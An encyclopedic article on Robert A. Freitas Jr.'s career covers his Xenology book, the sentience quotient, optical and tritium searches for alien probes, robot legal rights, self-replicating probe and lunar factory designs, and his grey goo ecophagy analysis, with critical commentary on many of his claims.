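# Robert A. Freitas Jr.: his career from xenology and NASA studies to nanomedicine

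## Physics, psychology, law and the search for alien probes, 1970s to 1986

Robert A. Freitas Jr. (born 1952) is an American researcher best known for *Nanomedicine*, a series of technical books on medical nanorobots, which are proposed robots about the size of a cell or smaller, with molecular-scale parts. He is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nanotechnology research organisation, and has headed Nanofactory Corporation since 2008. Earlier, he wrote about extraterrestrial life, searched for alien probes near the Earth and co-edited a NASA study of self-replicating lunar factories, which would build working copies of themselves from raw materials or supplied parts. He later moved into molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecular-scale machines to build products with each atom in a chosen place. Many claims that he did something first come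 from his own website or from organisations close to him, and they need checking one at a time.

Freitas earned a bachelor's degree in physics and psychology in 1974 at Harvey Mudd College, a science and engineering college in California. According to the college's *From Science Fiction to Medical Reality*, his physics professor, Thomas Helliwell, let him write a science fiction novel in place of the usual senior research. Freitas later told the journalist Graham Templeton, in *This Scientist Wrote the Ultimate Guide to Alien Weapons, Music, and Sex*, that a doctorate in physics "looked unappealing for various reasons". He went to law school at Santa Clara instead and received a Juris Doctor in 1978. Contracts and corporate law bored him. He took patent and international law and did a research project on "Survival Homicide in Space". He knew before he finished that he did not want to practise,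 but he completed the degree because he does not like to quit. He never sat the bar exam.

### Xenology

Freitas put much of his energy in those years into a book, *Xenology* (1979), titled with his name for the scientific study of all aspects of extraterrestrial life, intelligence and civilization. According to the preface he added when he put the book online, he began collecting material in 1974, wrote from 1975 to early 1979 on an electric typewriter, and ended with about 500,000 words, 150 illustrations and more than 4,000 references. He never wrote three of the 27 planned chapters: the introduction, the conclusion and a chapter on the spacecraft that had looked for life in the Solar System. The other 24 cover subjects ranging from planetary oceans and alien blood to weapons, governments, music and the etiquette of first contact.

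Forty scientists commented on parts of the draft, among them the astronomer Frank Drake, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the biologist Edward O. Wilson. Freitas told Templeton that most of them saw only the one or two chapters closest to their own subject, so they were not endorsing the whole book. Mainstream publishers turned it down. A literary agent then spent a couple of years offering it to publishers of speculative science and science fiction, who concluded that a book of that length would have to be priced too high. Freitas turned parts of it into about a dozen magazine articles. Robert Bradbury, who ran a life-extension company and also wrote about alien civilizations, scanned the typescript in 1999 and 2000, and Freitas put a corrected text online in December 2008.

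Nobody ever sold the book in print, although writers, including Templeton, often say that it came out in 1979. The mistake probably starts with the citation that Freitas recommends on the book's website, which lists the Xenology Research Institute, Sacramento, and the year 1979, as a citation for an ordinary published book would. He gave the institute as his affiliation on his papers in the 1980s.

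Freitas campaigned for the word "xenology" but did not coin it, and does not claim to have done so. He traces "xenologist" to a 1949 story by L. Sprague de Camp, and credits Robert Heinlein with the family of xeno- words, beginning with the novel *The Star Beast* (1954). In January 1983 Freitas recommended "xenology" in a short item in *Nature*. Two months later four specialists objected in the same journal, on behalf, they wrote, of "20 research groups in at least eight countries". They already used the word for the study of xenon in meteorites and wanted to keep it. Freitas, whose account is the source for this dispute, answers that their complaint does not affect xenobiology or any of the other xeno- words, and that usage has gone against them. Of 20,600 Google entries for "xenology" in December 2008, he counted 1,140 about xenon. The xenon researchers seem to have lost the word, but scientists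 settled on "astrobiology" instead of Freitas's term, which he conceded to Templeton may be best suited to science fiction.

### The sentience quotient

One idea from the book reached print in April 1984, in the magazine *Analog*. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, wanted a single scale for every possible thinking thing, from plants to beings far beyond human. He reasoned that a brain is better the more information it handles per second and the less it weighs, because a heavy brain runs into limits on heat removal and on the speed of internal signals. He therefore defined the sentience quotient, or SQ, as

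SQ = log₁₀ (I / M)

where I is the processing rate in bits per second and M is the mass of the processor in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times the processing per kilogram.

For humans he used a single neuron, which weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and handles 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. Dividing 10³ by 10⁻¹⁰ gives 10¹³, so the human SQ is about +13. Using ten billion neurons instead would give the same result, because the processing rate and the mass would both be ten billion times greater.

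The ends of the scale come from physics. The worst conceivable brain has the mass of the universe, 10⁵² kg, and takes the age of the universe, 10¹⁸ seconds, to process one bit, an SQ of −70. For the best, Freitas borrowed an argument from Hans Bremermann of Berkeley. Suppose each bit is an energy level. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the smallest energy one can distinguish in a time T is about h/T, where h is Planck's constant. A mass m contains energy mc², enough for mc²/(h/T) bits, which take time T to read. Dividing by T gives mc²/h bits per second, or about 10⁵⁰ per kilogram, an SQ of +50. Between these limits, Freitas put the Venus flytrap at about +1, an Apple II computer at +5, the Cray-1 supercomputer at about +9 and a hypothetical brain of superconducting switches at +23.

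Freitas acknowledged that SQ sets only an upper limit on a brain's potential, and that a high-SQ brain that is badly designed, badly programmed or very small "could still be very stupid". This limitation is more serious than his caveat suggests. By his own figures, honeybees and humans score roughly the same, and a thimbleful of human brain tissue scores the same as a whole brain. The formula ignores size and wiring, which account for the difference between a person and a bee.

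The result also depends on what one chooses to weigh. In the 1979 typescript, Freitas started with 10¹⁰ neurons, gave each 10³ connections and 10³ bits per second, took off a factor of 10⁴ for redundancy, and divided by a body mass of 100 kg. That made the human SQ 10. The estimate of human efficiency rose a thousandfold between the two versions only because he calculated it differently. The typescript also set levels of awareness at every tenth point, with consciousness at 10 and what he called "communality" at 20. He labelled these levels as speculation, and there is no data for any above ours.

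### The case for probes

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has mostly meant listening for radio signals. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that a distant civilization might send a messenger probe instead. Freitas took up the idea around 1980 and named this kind of search SETA, the search for extraterrestrial artifacts.

Critics said that probes need too much energy, take too long and are far harder to build than a transmitter. Freitas and Francisco Valdes, the astronomer with whom he did all his observing, answered each point in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)* (1985). On energy, they compared a one-gigawatt beacon running for a million years with a fleet of a million 100-kilogram probes, launched one a year, each to a different star at a tenth of the speed of light. They concluded that the two would need about the same energy. This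 holds if one counts only energy of motion for the probes, which gives roughly 4.5 × 10²² joules for the fleet against 3 × 10²² for the beacon. But rockets must also carry fuel, including fuel to stop. With the fusion rocket described in the same paper, which sets out five times as heavy as it arrives, the fleet's energy rises about sixfold, though it stays within a factor of ten of the beacon's. The stronger part of their argument is that the fleet would report on every star it reached, even where nobody would have heard a beacon.

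They treated time in the same way. Radio is faster, but the sender wants to complete a survey, and a probe does that in 100 to 1,000 years whether or not anyone at the other end has a receiver. If civilizations appear less often than once in that period, radio's greater speed hardly matters. On difficulty, they saw little merit in a simple device that is likely to fail at its job. A probe can also find life that has no technology, converse without waiting decades for each reply, and keep its makers' location secret. A self-copying probe, a design Freitas had published in 1980, would need only one launch.

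This argument is mostly reasoning about what an alien sender ought to prefer, and there is no known alien to check it against. Even if a sender should prefer probes, that does not show that a probe is in the Solar System now. The scientists who read *Xenology* were predictably divided. Freitas told Templeton that a few of the radio SETI people were sceptical, and named Barney Oliver in particular. Oliver had a stake in radio searches as co-editor of Project Cyclops, NASA's design study for a system to detect alien signals. Bracewell, who had a stake in the probe approach, "strongly approved".

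Freitas saw another reason to look in the Fermi paradox. This popular argument holds that other civilizations do not exist, because if they did they would have reached us by now, and they are not here. Freitas (1983), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)*, replied that nobody had checked whether they are here. He proposed testing an "Artifact Hypothesis" that some advanced civilization has run a long programme of exploring the galaxy with physical probes.

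Freitas (1983), in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*, sorted probes by their makers' intentions to decide where to point a telescope. He reasoned that people would already have noticed any object meant to be found, and that competent aliens could hide an object from any search. That left probes whose makers did not care whether they were found. Such a probe would need a good view of the Earth, which he took to be the most interesting place in the Solar System, along with sunlight for power and an orbit that stays stable for about a million years. Suitable places included orbits around the Earth beyond the radiation belts, orbits around the Moon, and several regions where the pulls of two bodies balance. A telescope that can make out ten-metre objects on the ground from those distances needs an aperture of 3 to 30 metres, and an unprotected object must measure between 0.2 and 20 metres to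 survive meteoroids for 100,000 to a million years. He settled on a target of 1 to 10 metres, about as dark as an asteroid.

The search area depends on what motive the aliens are assumed to have. In *An infrared search in our solar system*, another scientist assumed that aliens would need raw materials and recommended searching satellite data on the asteroid belt for objects with odd heat signatures.

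### Two optical searches

Freitas and Valdes concentrated on the Earth-Moon Lagrangian points, five positions where a small object can hold its position relative to both bodies. Two of them, L4 and L5, lie on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the Moon and 60 degrees behind it. The Sun's gravity makes these exact points unstable, but theorists had found large stable orbits around them, where an object's position can be predicted for any given night.

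Freitas and Valdes (1980), in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, used the 30-inch telescope at Leuschner Observatory in Lafayette, California, in August and September 1979. They took 90 photographs, 81 near L4 and L5 and nine of a star cluster for calibration. The telescope followed the predicted motion of a probe, so that a faint object would build up as a dot while the stars smeared. Halfway through each 20-minute exposure they jogged the telescope for a second, so that any real object would appear as a double image, which would help to distinguish it from flaws in the film. They found nothing down to about 14th magnitude. (Higher magnitudes are fainter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness.) They concluded that no object at least as large as the Skylab space station and at least as reflective as the Moon was parked at either point or in the predicted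 orbits. That conclusion is a bit strong, because the photographs only sampled those orbits at intervals, and they call the search preliminary themselves.

For the second search they had a better instrument, the 61-centimetre Burrell Schmidt telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona, whose wide field suits surveys. *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points* (Valdes and Freitas, 1983) is based on 137 photographic plates they took between February 1981 and March 1982. Both men examined every plate separately with a stereoscopic microscope. They also tried detection software on six priority plates, but five had too many star trails for it to work. The sizes below assume an object as reflective as the Moon.

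| Region | Sky covered | Faintest magnitude | Smallest detectable object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around L4 | 48° × 5° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| Around L5 | 55–60° × 5° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| L3, on the far side of the Earth from the Moon | 25° × 13° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| Around the Moon, including L1 and L2 | 15° × 24° | 10–18 | 3–30 m, or about double if moving with the Moon |
| L2 of the Sun and Earth | 14° × 14° | 14–16 | 20–40 m |

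Again they found no probes, although the plates of the last region showed many ordinary asteroids. Their 1985 paper gives a more favourable detection limit for that region, 17th to 19th magnitude and objects of 4 to 10 metres. The table uses the safer figure from the original observing report in *Icarus*.

Freitas describes these as the first SETI searches for orbiting artifacts with optical telescopes. The SETI Institute's entry *A search for natural or artificial objects* confirms the 1979 search and its purpose, but not that it was the first. Other astronomers had photographed the same regions earlier. One of them, J. R. Bruman, used the 48-inch telescope at Palomar to reach 15th to 17th magnitude near L4, fainter than the Leuschner photographs reached. Freitas and Valdes cite his work as a search for discrete objects and don't mention alien probes in connection with it.

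The plates rule out a metre-sized, undisguised object with the Moon's reflectivity near L3, L4 or L5 at the time, provided that it stayed close to the plane of the Moon's orbit and moved at roughly the expected speed. A smaller or much darker object could have escaped detection, as could one almost anywhere else. The plates covered only about half of the possible orbits around the Moon, and Freitas and Valdes estimated that at least 90 per cent of the region around the Earth had not been searched to any serious depth. Finding the smallest likely probe would take a telescope that reaches magnitude 27 or 28.

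Freitas worked out what a fuller search would need. If each exposure has a small chance p of catching the object, the chance of at least one detection in n exposures is 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so 99 per cent confidence requires np to be about 4.6. The wide-field telescope at Palomar, using a tenth of its dark hours for two years per region, could find objects of about 3 to 5 metres everywhere except in the orbits around the Earth, where the limit would be about 40 metres. Finding nothing would still not refute the Artifact Hypothesis, because Freitas had excluded well-hidden probes at the start as impossible to test for.

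### The tritium search

The third search used radio to look for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Nature makes very little of it, and its half-life is only about 12 years, so almost none survives in space. Tritium atoms emit at 1,516 MHz, in the quiet band between the natural lines of hydrogen and hydroxyl where many SETI researchers expected beacons. Freitas (1985), in *Observable Characteristics of Extraterrestrial Technological Civilizations*, added that a civilization running on nuclear fusion might leak enough tritium fuel to surround its star with a detectable cloud. Either way, a signal at this frequency would be hard to explain as natural.

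Valdes and Freitas (1986), in *A Search for the Tritium Hyperfine Line from Nearby Stars*, observed 108 objects from 28 June to 10 July 1983 with the 26-metre dish at Hat Creek in northern California and detected no signals. Fifty-three of the objects were nearby stars. The rest were nebulae, galaxies, planets and other objects, included in case they produced something unexpected. In wide channels of 4,883 Hz, suited to a warm gas cloud, the search reached a sensitivity of 5 to 14 × 10⁻²⁴ watts per square metre per channel. For the 12 most Sun-like stars within 20 light-years, they also used 76 Hz channels, suited to a beacon, and reached 0.7 to 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

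They estimated that the narrow channels would have detected an 8-megawatt transmitter on a dish like Hat Creek's within 20 light-years, or a 0.2-megawatt one at the star Tau Ceti. The second number looks too low, because scaling the first for Tau Ceti's distance and the longer time they spent on it gives about 1 megawatt. The null result therefore excludes a strong, steady beacon at this one frequency, pointed at us during those two weeks. Their method would have missed bursts much shorter than half an hour. The result is also only weak evidence against fusion industry, because the telescope could barely have detected the leakage Freitas had predicted.

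On his website and in his preface, Freitas calls this the first radio SETI search at the tritium line. The paper makes the narrower and more accurate claim that no one had reported a search of individual stars there. A Soviet survey in 1972 had already swept across the frequency with a simple antenna that took in the whole sky at low sensitivity.

### Rights for extraterrestrials and robots

Freitas also applied his legal training to questions about extraterrestrials. His first two published articles, in 1977, dealt with the legal rights of extraterrestrials who landed on Earth. *Xenology* has a long section on the same subject, covering alien animals, the legal standards of personhood, and extraterrestrial persons under American law.

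He asked a similar question about machines in *The Legal Rights of Robots* (Freitas, 1985), published in the magazine *Student Lawyer*. The byline calls him "a California lawyer", which is wrong if it means a member of the bar. The article is playful and its forecasts have aged badly (one was that most new homes would offer a domestic robot by 2010), but it does make an argument.

Under the law as it stood, Freitas writes, a robot was property, with neither rights nor duties, so it could not commit a crime or be the victim of one. But the legal definition of a person has changed over time, and has at various times excluded black people, women, children, foreigners, Jews, prisoners and corporations. Freitas argues that a self-aware robot that speaks English, recognises moral alternatives and can choose between them should therefore count as a person too, and asks why it should not then have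 all the rights and duties of a citizen. He cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought that discriminating by the hardness of a body was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

He sees early signs of change in the courts, where judges had issued a warrant to search a computer for evidence and had found pilots negligent for not trusting an autopilot. Shop computers were already placing orders with warehouse computers, and he regards these orders as contracts between machines. Robots with rights would also be legally liable, and he suggests that courts hold a robot to the standard of a "reasonable computer" of its generation.

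A robot's mind is software, which an owner can copy, move or erase. Freitas concludes that the rights should belong to the program and not the body, and then lists the legal problems that arise. If a robot commits a felony under one program and the police arrest it while it is running another, have they arrested the culprit? Are all copies of the guilty program guilty? Is it murder to destroy a robot when a backup exists? Does a program's right to life mean a right to run, or only a right to sit in storage? He decides that human law fits robots poorly and that legislators would need new categories of offence.

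The argument depends on the step from certain abilities to personhood, and the list of former nonpersons does not support that step. The people on the list were human beings whom the law had wronged, and they already had whatever it is that earns rights. Corporations are on it for a different reason. They have no awareness, and the law calls them persons because that is useful. Small children have rights even though they can neither speak nor make moral choices. The history shows that legal status can change, but not that speech and moral choice are what should change it.

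A better version of Freitas's test needs a reason why these abilities matter. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, also requires complex thought and communication, but adds a sense of self, with a concern for one's own plan of life, and an ability to live in a community with others. The concern for a life plan supplies the missing reason. A machine might discuss moral choices in good English without caring what happens to it, and it would then be unclear what its rights would protect. Freitas may mean "self-aware" to cover this concern, but he offers no way to tell whether a robot is self-aware.

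Citizenship requires more than personhood, since foreigners are persons but cannot vote. The essay *A case for artificial intelligence (AI) rights* accepts that a rational, autonomous and sensitive machine would have moral standing, but limits its rights to protection against arbitrary harm.

His precedents are weaker than he makes them sound. A court that faults a pilot for ignoring the autopilot is judging the pilot, and gives the autopilot no more legal standing than a hospital monitor has when a doctor ignores it. Later American cases support this reading. In one, described by Atlas Obscura, the court let a submersible robot take possession of a disputed shipwreck, but as an extension of its operators. Metafuture's *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century* forecasts, more cynically, that robots will gain rights only when granting them props up the economic system. They would then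 follow corporations in gaining rights for economic reasons, largely regardless of their capacity for moral choice.

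## Self-replicating machines: the NASA study, the grey goo paper and the 2004 survey

In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. In his simplest version, the machine sits in a "sea" of ready-made parts, picks out the ones listed on its instruction tape, joins them into a second machine, copies the tape into it and switches it on. Freitas took on the harder case, in which the machine must also make the parts from rock and gas.

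### The self-reproducing probe

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a starship, REPRO, that could reproduce itself. He started from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed fusion rocket that would fly past Barnard's Star. REPRO has to stop at its destination, so it needs a braking rocket twice the size of Daedalus, and a far larger stage to bring that rocket up to speed. The ship weighs 10.7 million tonnes, about 200 times as much as Daedalus, and nearly 95 per cent of that is fuel. It accelerates for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for about four.

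The payload of about 1,000 tonnes includes a 443-tonne package called SEED, which lands on a moon about 100 kilometres across, orbiting a planet like Jupiter. The moon supplies metals, and the planet's atmosphere supplies helium-3 and deuterium for fusion fuel. SEED first spends 500 years growing into FACTORY, a 346,000-tonne complex, which then takes another 500 years to build one new REPRO with a new SEED aboard.

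Freitas included the factory stage because growth compounds. He wrote the mass of the growing SEED as

M(t) = M₀ e^(Xt)

where M₀ is 443 tonnes and X is the growth rate. Reaching 346,000 tonnes in 500 years takes growth of only 1.3 per cent a year, or a doubling every 52 years. If SEED began on the starship at once, with only the machines it had brought, it would need 390,000 years.

Thirteen kinds of robot do the work, and SEED carries nine of them. Miners dig ore, Chemists extract the elements, Metallurgists make alloys, Fabricators make parts and Assemblers put them together, while balloon-borne Aerostats filter fuel from the planet's atmosphere. FACTORY has to process 3,860 kilograms of ore a second, about two-thirds of it to get enough molybdenum. Electronics are the other bottleneck, because making FACTORY's computers on time would take chip-making robots weighing more than SEED. In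 Freitas's solution, half of the robots set aside for this job spend 267 years making only more of themselves, then switch to making electronics.

The figures look more precise than they are. Freitas assumed that SEED contains the elements in roughly the proportions the American economy consumed from 1972 to 1976, excluding materials such as sand and the carbon black in tyres. He assumed that several kinds of robot would each weigh one tonne and match the output of a human factory worker, and that computers could run the whole system unattended for a thousand years. He wrote that the design was "not a set of blueprints" and that its ultimate feasibility was unknown. The paper does show that the masses and times are consistent with each other if one accepts the Daedalus design.

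REPRO would cost about 100 times as much as Daedalus, so it is worth the money only if its descendants explore at least 100 times as many systems. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, concluded that self-reproducing probes are better for searches of more than 1,000 stars, extending beyond 100 light-years. One REPRO would use a negligible share of a planetary system's material, but Freitas expected that people who found one on a moon of Jupiter would see it as what the physicist Freeman Dyson called a "technological cancer" and try to destroy it.

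In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib with first suggesting such a probe in the scientific literature, in 1974. Freitas added the engineering estimate.

### The lunar factory

The paper came out in July 1980. By then Freitas was at the University of Santa Clara for a ten-week summer study, which NASA ran with the American Society for Engineering Education. According to the abstract of *Advanced automation for space missions*, the participants examined four possible missions: an intelligent Earth-sensing system, an autonomous space explorer, an automated factory in space and a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Freitas worked on the replicating systems team and was the study editor. He and William Gilbreath of NASA's Ames Research Center edited the final report, which NASA published in 1982.

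The lunar design drew directly on the probe paper. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the team compared the probe's SEED with others' estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories, and settled on a trial value of 100 tonnes. The team thought that NASA could land this much and that several components would not work if they were much smaller. They chose a replication time of one year on similar grounds. The factory's mass and replication time are therefore assumptions, and the team calculated whether a plausible machine could meet them.

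The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across and draw about 1.7 megawatts, although the estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5. It has eight main units:

- a network of radio beacons that tells the mobile robots where they are
- five paving robots, which melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a basalt floor
- mining robots, which dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and fill its inner edge with waste
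- a chemical section, which separates the minerals and extracts the elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid
- a fabrication section, which casts parts in basalt and metal, finishes them with lasers and makes electronics
- an assembly section, which builds machines that mobile robots then install at the rim
- a roof of solar cells, three or four metres up
- a central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation

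The factory takes a year to set up. After that, it can expand, build a new seed for another site or make goods. The team preferred full automation, which was the harder engineering problem, but accepted that people could run the factory by remote control from Earth, or even live at the factory and help.

In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) expected products from solar power satellites to thousands of small rovers that could survey the whole Moon in a few years. They wanted NASA to start at once, and included draft work statements and a list of institutions that might do the work.

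Freitas calls the report the first published technical engineering study of self-replicating physical machines, but his own probe paper appeared two years earlier and gives masses and power needs for its robots. It would be fairer to say that the team produced the first detailed design for a self-replicating factory near Earth.

### Closure, vitamin parts and doubling

The most useful idea in the study is closure, the degree to which a system can make everything it consists of. Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information, and ask whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

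Designers work toward closure by repeatedly listing the parts that the factory cannot make and adding machines to make them. Those machines have parts of their own, so the list grows without end unless each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. With an average of one half, for example, 10,000 original parts lead to 5,000 more, then 2,500, and so on, for a total of 20,000.

For raw materials there is a formula. The extraction ratio of an element is

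R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished factory, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemistry recovers. Suppose that an element makes up 1 per cent of the factory and 0.1 per cent of the soil, and that the plant recovers half of it. R is then 20, so the robots must dig 20 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. If they dig only 10, they get half of what they need, and closure drops to 99.5 per cent.

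This example also shows the problem with measuring closure by mass, because the missing half per cent might be in every computer chip. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90 to 96 per cent closure, and the rest, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, had to come from Earth as "vitamin parts". The NASA team aimed for 100 per cent closure of materials. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team achieved this on paper by avoiding many of the rarer elements in its design, and that the seed included a 7-tonne chip plant.

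With full closure, the factory doubles every year after the set-up year, growing to two seeds' worth of machinery by the end of year two and 1,024 by the end of year eleven. It then weighs about 100,000 tonnes, uses 1.7 gigawatts, measures nearly 4 kilometres across and can produce its own weight in goods every year.

Freitas and Zachary also give a much higher forecast of a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. Simple doubling gives about 51,000 tonnes after ten years and 13 million after 18. The larger figures assume that all the machines work together on each new unit, so that every addition starts contributing immediately. A real production line is often useless until it is complete, so simple doubling is the better guide, although it also makes no allowance for breakdowns.

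### What became of the proposal

NASA never built the factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later volunteer project to update the design. The project's technical leader, Valenti Pineda, hoped to reach 99 per cent self-replication by weight and then work on the last 1 per cent.

Researchers still use the 1980 study as a starting point. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), a conference abstract, cites it and proposes landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it replicates. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* describes the work of Alex Ellery at Carleton University in Canada, who wants a machine that makes most of its own parts. Early versions might get their circuits, motors and sensors from Earth, parts the article still calls "vitamins".

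Vitamins, the parts a machine cannot make for itself, weaken the economic case for self-replication. *Are self replicating machines feasible* puts the cost of landing a one-tonne seed on the Moon at $2 billion, or $2 million a kilogram, which a thousand copies would bring down to $2,000 a kilogram. But if closure is only 96 per cent, so that 4 per cent of each copy's mass must come from Earth at the same launch price, the cost cannot fall below $80,000 a kilogram, however many copies are made.

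Later papers also cover self-replicating interstellar probes. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) states its main claim in its title. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, discusses recent claims that such probes must fail after some number of generations and so would never spread far through the galaxy. Freitas had left this question open in 1980, when he suggested that a FACTORY could keep producing probes until its accumulated errors became lethal.

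### The grey goo paper

Twenty years after the NASA study, Freitas turned to the danger of replicators multiplying out of control. K. Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular nanotechnology, had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-replicating machines might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in *Wired* magazine. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy wanted people to "relinquish" emerging biological, information and nanotechnologies, and that the campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

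Freitas replied with calculations in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), issued as a preprint by Zyvex, the nanotechnology company where he then worked. "Ecophagy" is his word for runaway nanorobots consuming the living environment, a scenario popularly called grey goo.

Living things are the likely target because they contain both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. Freitas assumed that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23 per cent of it carbon. If nothing held them back, the descendants of one such machine could turn all of this carbon into nanorobots in a little over two hours. Travel would slow them down, since machines drifting on the wind from a single site would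 need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million sites.

Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of nanorobots gives off about 100 megajoules. A population that doubles every 100 seconds then gives off a megawatt per kilogram. It would heat the Earth to an average of 27 °C when it had converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and it would have to slow down to avoid heating the planet further. The time for the last doubling is

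t = E / (4πr²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the heat released, r is the Earth's radius, ε is how well its surface radiates (0.97 in his calculation), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the highest temperature that the machines can allow and P is the heat arriving from the Sun. The bottom line is the spare heat that the Earth can radiate away at that temperature. For a warming of 4 °C, which Freitas took as the threshold for immediate detection, the answer is about 20 months. Faster machines run hotter and are easier to spot. Slower ones would need many years, and regrowing plants would replace part of what they ate.

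Freitas's figure of 20 months looks too long on his own numbers. It corresponds to an E of 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But only 23 per cent of that matter can become nanorobots, and half of them already exist when the last doubling begins. Freitas also estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. With E corrected to about 6 × 10²² joules, the last doubling takes roughly two months, which still gives some warning but much less than the 20 months he gave.

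The assumption of 100 megajoules is even easier to challenge. Drexler had argued that very efficient machines might give off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas concedes that, by his own formula, such machines could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. He answers that nobody has a design for such a machine, that early ones are unlikely to be much more efficient than natural enzymes, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be wasteful. The comparison with enzymes is weak because his figure for them, 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, is roughly the energy that plants store in their tissue, not the heat they waste. The heat argument may well hold for early, crude replicators, but it is little reassurance about later ones.

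Freitas also considered machines that grow on something else first and attack living things afterwards.

| Scenario | What the machines live on | Speed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide in the deep sea | One copy every 1,000 seconds (assumed) | A 1 °C change over 100 m of water near the sea floor |
| Grey dust | Air and sunlight | Blots out the Sun in 2 days | 1 per cent dimming, 3.5 hours before full darkness |
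| Grey lichen | Rock and sunlight | Equals the mass of all life in 2.6 years | Unfamiliar particles in soil samples |

Grey dust is the hardest case for Freitas's conclusion that every scenario allows early detection. He proposes countering it with a fleet of nanorobots, released from a million sites, that would sweep the air with a net covering the whole Earth. One sweep would take 24 hours, but there would be only 3.5 hours of warning unless better dust monitors raised the alarm earlier. Freitas points out that the dust's growth stops being exponential once the sky is dark, so the fleet could catch up, but only if it were already built and in place.

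In a fourth scenario, attackers multiply in secret, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. About 40 grams of them, spread through the body, could kill a person in one second. Freitas imagines about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year to catch the attackers early.

His main recommendations were an immediate international moratorium on artificial life in non-biological hardware, constant infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth to find unexplained hot spots, and long-term research on defences. By artificial life he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own, so software simulations could continue. The moratorium was far narrower than what Joy wanted, since most nanotechnology would carry on.

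The Foresight Institute's *Thinking about nanotech accidents* recommended the paper to people attending one of the institute's meetings. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had too few, but had "a number of concerns" and disliked the unfamiliar words in the title. Joy called the paper the first detailed published analysis of the grey goo problem that he knew of. His statement is better evidence of priority than most because he was an opponent.

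Later in 2000, however, Joy objected to the whole idea of a "nanoshield". His objection is understandable, since Freitas's full protection would put robots inside every living thing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop defences. That is a reasonable argument against a ban that only some people obey, but it does not show that the shield would be safe.

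### The 2004 survey

Freitas wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* with Ralph Merkle, his main collaborator in nanotechnology. "Kinematic" means that the replicators are physical objects rather than patterns in a computer. The book reviews theory and experiments from von Neumann onwards, including the probe, the lunar factory and proposals for molecular machines. Freitas and Merkle say that interest in the field had revived since 1999, as researchers realised that some replicating systems are simple enough to demonstrate in a laboratory.

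They also mapped possible replicators along 137 dimensions. Each dimension is a design choice, such as whether the machine carries its own instructions, what materials it uses, where it gets its energy and whether its copies can evolve, and any particular replicator is one combination of these choices.

The map is meant to help with safety because a machine could consume the biosphere only if it carried its own instructions, lived on natural materials, found energy outdoors and moved around. A designer or regulator can rule out such a machine by forbidding one or two of these abilities. In the ecophagy paper, Freitas had already recommended one such restriction, Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which the machines receive their instructions from outside and cannot continue without them. Requiring a vitamin part that does not exist in nature would have a similar effect, so incomplete closure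 could make replicators safer on Earth, although it is a drawback on the Moon.

This works well against accidents but much less well against someone who wants to build a dangerous machine, since the same map shows which features to include.

The journal *Artificial Life* published a review of the book in its winter 2006 issue. That year the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, gave Freitas its Guardian Award. The foundation also hosts a copy of the ecophagy paper.

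## The Nanomedicine books and the designs for medical nanorobots, from 1994

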